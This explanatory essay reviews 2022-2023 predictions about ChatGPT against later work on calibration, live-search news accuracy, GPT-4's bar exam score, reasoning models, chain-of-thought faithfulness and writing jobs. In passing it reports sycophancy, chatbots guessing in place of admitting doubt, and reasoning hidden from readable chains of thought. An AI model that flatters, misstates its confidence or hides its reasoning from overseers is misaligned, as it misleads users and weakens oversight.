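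*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies this idea and finds that pretrained models are well calibrated on meaning, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. It also compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated than a third that was also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses people's choices between answers. Writing out reasoning before the answer could also break calibration. The paper's theory is that a model is calibrated when it can estimate how likely each possible answer is before it starts writing, which it cannot do if it has to work out the answer as it writes.

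Developers can correct some of the errors in a fine-tuned model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this using the confidence of a purely pretrained model, without needing a set of correct answers. With a small Google model as the pretrained reference, this cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 21% to 7%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds another round of fine-tuning for the same purpose. So a model's probabilities can support a useful confidence indicator, at least for short questions with clear answers. But a paragraph of news or legal advice contains many claims, and readers could not tell from a single percentage which of them to doubt.

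Scharth's indicator would have drawn on user feedback instead, which is a weaker basis. Ratings could be informative for code, because a programmer who runs it soon finds out whether it works. But someone who asks for an obscure person's birthday usually doesn't know the answer, and few other users will have asked the same question, so feedback would be scarcest for the rare facts that models most often get wrong. An indicator trained on ratings would also predict whether users approve of an answer, and they approve of flattering answers even when the advice is bad. User reports would be more useful if experts checked a sample of them and developers used the results to correct the model's own probabilities.

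Even a good indicator could do harm if people misread it. When a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence, one answer in ten should still be false. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which presents another correction method, warns that better calibration may increase trust in answers that are wrong.

### Live search and the news

Static knowledge is an extreme case of the missing-fact problem, because an event after the end of training never appears in the training text. Developers have largely dealt with this by connecting chatbots to search engines. The software runs a search and adds text from the results to the prompt. The model then predicts its answer from the longer text, with no change to its parameters. By March 2023, Scharth was describing Microsoft's Bing, which combined GPT-4 with a search engine, as an alternative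 way to use the model.

Search helps with facts a model never learned, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. But a model can misread a page or draw on an unreliable one, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. Their rate of false information nearly doubled over the same period.

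The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 common questions in May and June 2025. They worked in 14 languages and told each assistant to use reporting from their own organisation where possible. The journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

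They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's poor overall result came mainly from its sourcing. Asking for a particular broadcaster's material may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The journalists were also judging how companies had treated the work of the journalists' own employers.

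The errors show how chatbots can still rely on static knowledge when they search the web. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Significant problems other than sourcing affected 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed repeatedly in news reports, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

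The assistants rarely admitted doubt. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes questions individual broadcasters added. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini could not give a simple "we don't know" and offered explanation instead.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, so the comparison isn't exact. In July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the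 October 2025 results.

Scharth suggested that ChatGPT could serve as an alternative to Google, and a smaller test in 2026 compared chatbots with search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. This supports Scharth's suggestion for questions with a false premise, but not necessarily for breaking news or questions whose answers are hard to find.

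Chatbots did less well in other 2026 tests. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports another risk of live search, since a chatbot can find a propaganda site as easily as a newspaper.

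These errors matter more as people come to rely on chatbots for news. One in five Britons now uses AI to access it, according to an Ofcom survey (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Scharth saw it as an advantage that ChatGPT answers directly, so users don't have to sift through websites, but sifting also gave them a chance to notice mistakes. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), so most will not discover when a cited page fails to support the answer.

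## Whether larger models would bring better reasoning and originality

In his 2023 article, Scharth asked whether more data and computing power would eventually make language models reliable, or whether researchers would need a different approach. He left the question open, but he saw GPT-4 as an example of scaling, a scaled-up GPT-3.5 with safety improvements rather than a new paradigm. He added that it had the same kinds of faults as earlier models, including reasoning errors, biases and invented facts.

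The claim about scale was an inference, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret and said little about its design except that it was a transformer trained on public and licensed data. But OpenAI's launch announcement supports the claim, describing GPT-4 as "the latest milestone in OpenAI's effort in scaling up deep learning" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The safety improvements are better documented, as OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Unlike earlier GPT models, GPT-4 could also read images, but Scharth pointed out that Microsoft had released a language model with that ability a few weeks earlier.

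The old faults that remain in GPT-4 are weaker evidence of how OpenAI built it, because a model built with a new method can have the same faults. Today's reasoning models, for example, still state falsehoods.

### How big an improvement GPT-4 was

Scharth's most striking evidence of progress was that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this ranking depended on an unusually weak comparison group, apparently people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He also estimated GPT-4's rank against stronger groups.

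| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

So GPT-4 was closer to an average new lawyer than to an outstanding one, and it wrote worse essays than most. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was still large, from 213 to 298 points out of 400, because changing the comparison group doesn't alter the raw scores.

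Scharth noted that the improvement could also look small, since human judges preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the most advanced GPT-3.5 only about 61% of the time. OpenAI reports 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fits Scharth's description, and 70.2% against another version of GPT-3.5. The judges compared answers to 5,214 prompts from OpenAI's users without knowing which model wrote each answer. Both models can answer many everyday requests well, so a test like this can miss a large improvement on hard problems.

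He also cited exams on which GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, including art history and English language. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in art history, so GPT-4 could not improve on it. The English language result is more informative because both models got 2 out of 5.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, reached a similar verdict the same week. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, he called GPT-4 better in quantity but not in quality, and wrote that it solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. He went further than Scharth, arguing that OpenAI's secrecy left nobody able to explain the model's successes or predict its failures, and agreeing with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" on the way to human-level AI.

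### Reasoning models

In May 2024 Scharth was still describing the future of scaling as "a hot topic of debate among experts". Some critics, he noted, thought GPT-4o handled text only slightly better than the model before it. Four months later OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. It scored six times higher than GPT-4o on competition mathematics and eight times higher on coding problems, according to Breunig (2025), in *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?*

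The method began as a prompting trick. In 2022, researchers found that language models made fewer mistakes in simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt included worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step". This text is called a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to write one without being asked, and *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* describes how most new language models came to do the same during 2025.

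Extra steps help because a transformer performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it must produce the first digit of an answer after 96 rounds of calculation, however hard the question. Written steps give it more rounds and a place to keep intermediate results. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them to get 1,692. Predicting each line from the one before is much easier than predicting the answer directly from the question. The model can also detect a mistake and start again before it gives its final answer.

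Developers teach models to use these steps well through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open reasoning model R1, has its model attempt each problem several times. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

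Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When successes are rare, each one therefore changes the model more than a failure does. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

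A model can learn to reason without being shown worked examples. DeepSeek trained one version of its model this way, and its score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% while its chains of thought grew longer. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a similar process, in which o1 learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors.

This training works best where answers are easy to check. For that reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at a narrow set of abstract tasks. The University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn't always better* describes a study with Anthropic in which extra reasoning time sometimes made models less accurate.

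### Scale or new methods

Many researchers took reasoning models as a sign that size mattered less than before. The psychologist Igor Grossmann told IEEE Spectrum that "the next revolution will not be about scale". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to this view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that most of the recent growth in what models can do comes from better algorithms rather than added computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates, so those much more capable models used less than about five times as much computation.

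*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a given model with a sixth of the computation after one year and a 36th after two. The estimate covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning training contributed.

Computing power still matters, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Reasoning training also depends on a strong pretrained model, since a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Scharth's question therefore has a mixed answer. New methods produced most of the later progress, but developers applied them to large language models instead of replacing those models. That also counts against the "off-ramp" view,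 because the systems that went furthest beyond GPT-4 build directly on its design.

### Whether the models reason

The computer scientist Dan Klein, quoted in The Star's *How artificial intelligence reasons* (2025), defines reasoning as extra work that a system does after someone asks it a question. Reasoning models do this, but researchers disagree about whether the extra work follows a logical procedure that carries over to new problems.

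Apple researchers challenged the idea in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on increasingly hard puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy collapsed. They also wrote shorter chains of thought on the hardest puzzles, although they had room to write more. ITPro's *Are reasoning models fundamentally flawed?* described this as giving up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after five in a river-crossing puzzle with a shorter solution.

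A collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the method. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve disks (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time. A careful person working without notes would fail in much the same way. But accumulated errors can't explain why Claude failed so early at the river crossing, or why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

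Some critics replied that the models weren't allowed to use tools in the tests. A few lines of code can print every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can write and run code doesn't need to list thousands of moves itself. This is a good defence of AI systems as people now use them, since coding agents routinely run programs, but it doesn't show what the model can do unaided. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University had results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

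Other experiments cast doubt on whether a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace written steps. In a third study, which tested leading open models, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

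These results make sense because developers train the models with rewards that depend on the final answer, so a useless sentence in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that such training encourages accurate chains of thought.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the extra text makes useful patterns from training easier to retrieve, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. That could explain why Claude did so much better on the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise with many published solutions. But an inaccurate chain of thought doesn't prove that the model didn't reason. In the Dallas experiment, Anthropic's researchers found an intermediate step about Texas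 inside the model that never appeared in its text. The written steps are separate from the internal calculation, and most of these experiments tested only the written steps.

Part of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie argue that many reasoning tasks don't require the symbolic reasoning that philosophers have traditionally linked to understanding. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes the other side in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and discusses why AI doesn't think or reason like people. Her research found models using superficial shortcuts to solve visual puzzles, but she agrees that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary language models.

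Users need to know when they can trust an answer they can't check. A correct proof is correct however the model found it, but a model that uses a shortcut to reach a legal or medical opinion may get the next case wrong. Reading the model's chain of thought offers limited protection, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text. Reading it may soon help even less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

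### Originality and critical thinking

In 2022 Scharth wrote that AI systems "do not have the same capacity for originality and critical thinking as humans do". The strongest evidence against his claim about originality now comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

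No training text contained this proof, so Claude's contribution can't have been a copy. It is harder to say how much of the originality was Claude's. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's one-attempt solution to the unit distance problem in May 2026 is a clearer case of a model working alone. In both cases, people had chosen the question long before. Mathematics also has an agreed test of success, which a novel or a new research programme lacks. The proofs show that a language model can have original ideas, but not that it is equally original in every field.

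Critical thinking is harder to test, because it includes noticing a bad premise and doubting one's own answer. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google measured something close to the second in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but each grew out of one that some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average fell to 86%. A small error rate can produce a drop of that size. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time.

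The exam shows that strong models still make mistakes few people would make. However, its questions aren't representative of everyday ones, and 73% of the errors involved visual perception, so the results reveal more about perception than judgment. Sycophancy is better evidence for Scharth's doubts about critical thinking, because a chatbot that sides with a user who is clearly in the wrong has failed to question what it was told.

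### Professional writers

Scharth also wrote in 2022 that there was "no sign" ChatGPT would replace professional writers any time soon, but signs appeared within months. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied more than a million jobs posted on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. Posts for writing jobs fell most, by about 30%.

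The comparison with other jobs makes a general slump on the platform an unlikely cause. But the study counts only advertisements for short freelance contracts, so it doesn't measure writers' incomes or demand for staff writers or books. Clients who stopped advertising may have used ChatGPT instead, or asked one writer to do more with its help. A 30% fall is also well short of replacement. Scharth was right that writers would not disappear soon, but demand for some of their work was already weakening when the study ended, and the models of that time were far less capable than today's.

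Later evidence on paid work is broader but less specific to writing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice the score of the next models in its table. The index covers projects that someone has already defined, and it doesn't measure whether clients will accept the results in practice. Claude Fable 5.2 also still fails on more than half of the projects, so someone has to be able to identify those failures.
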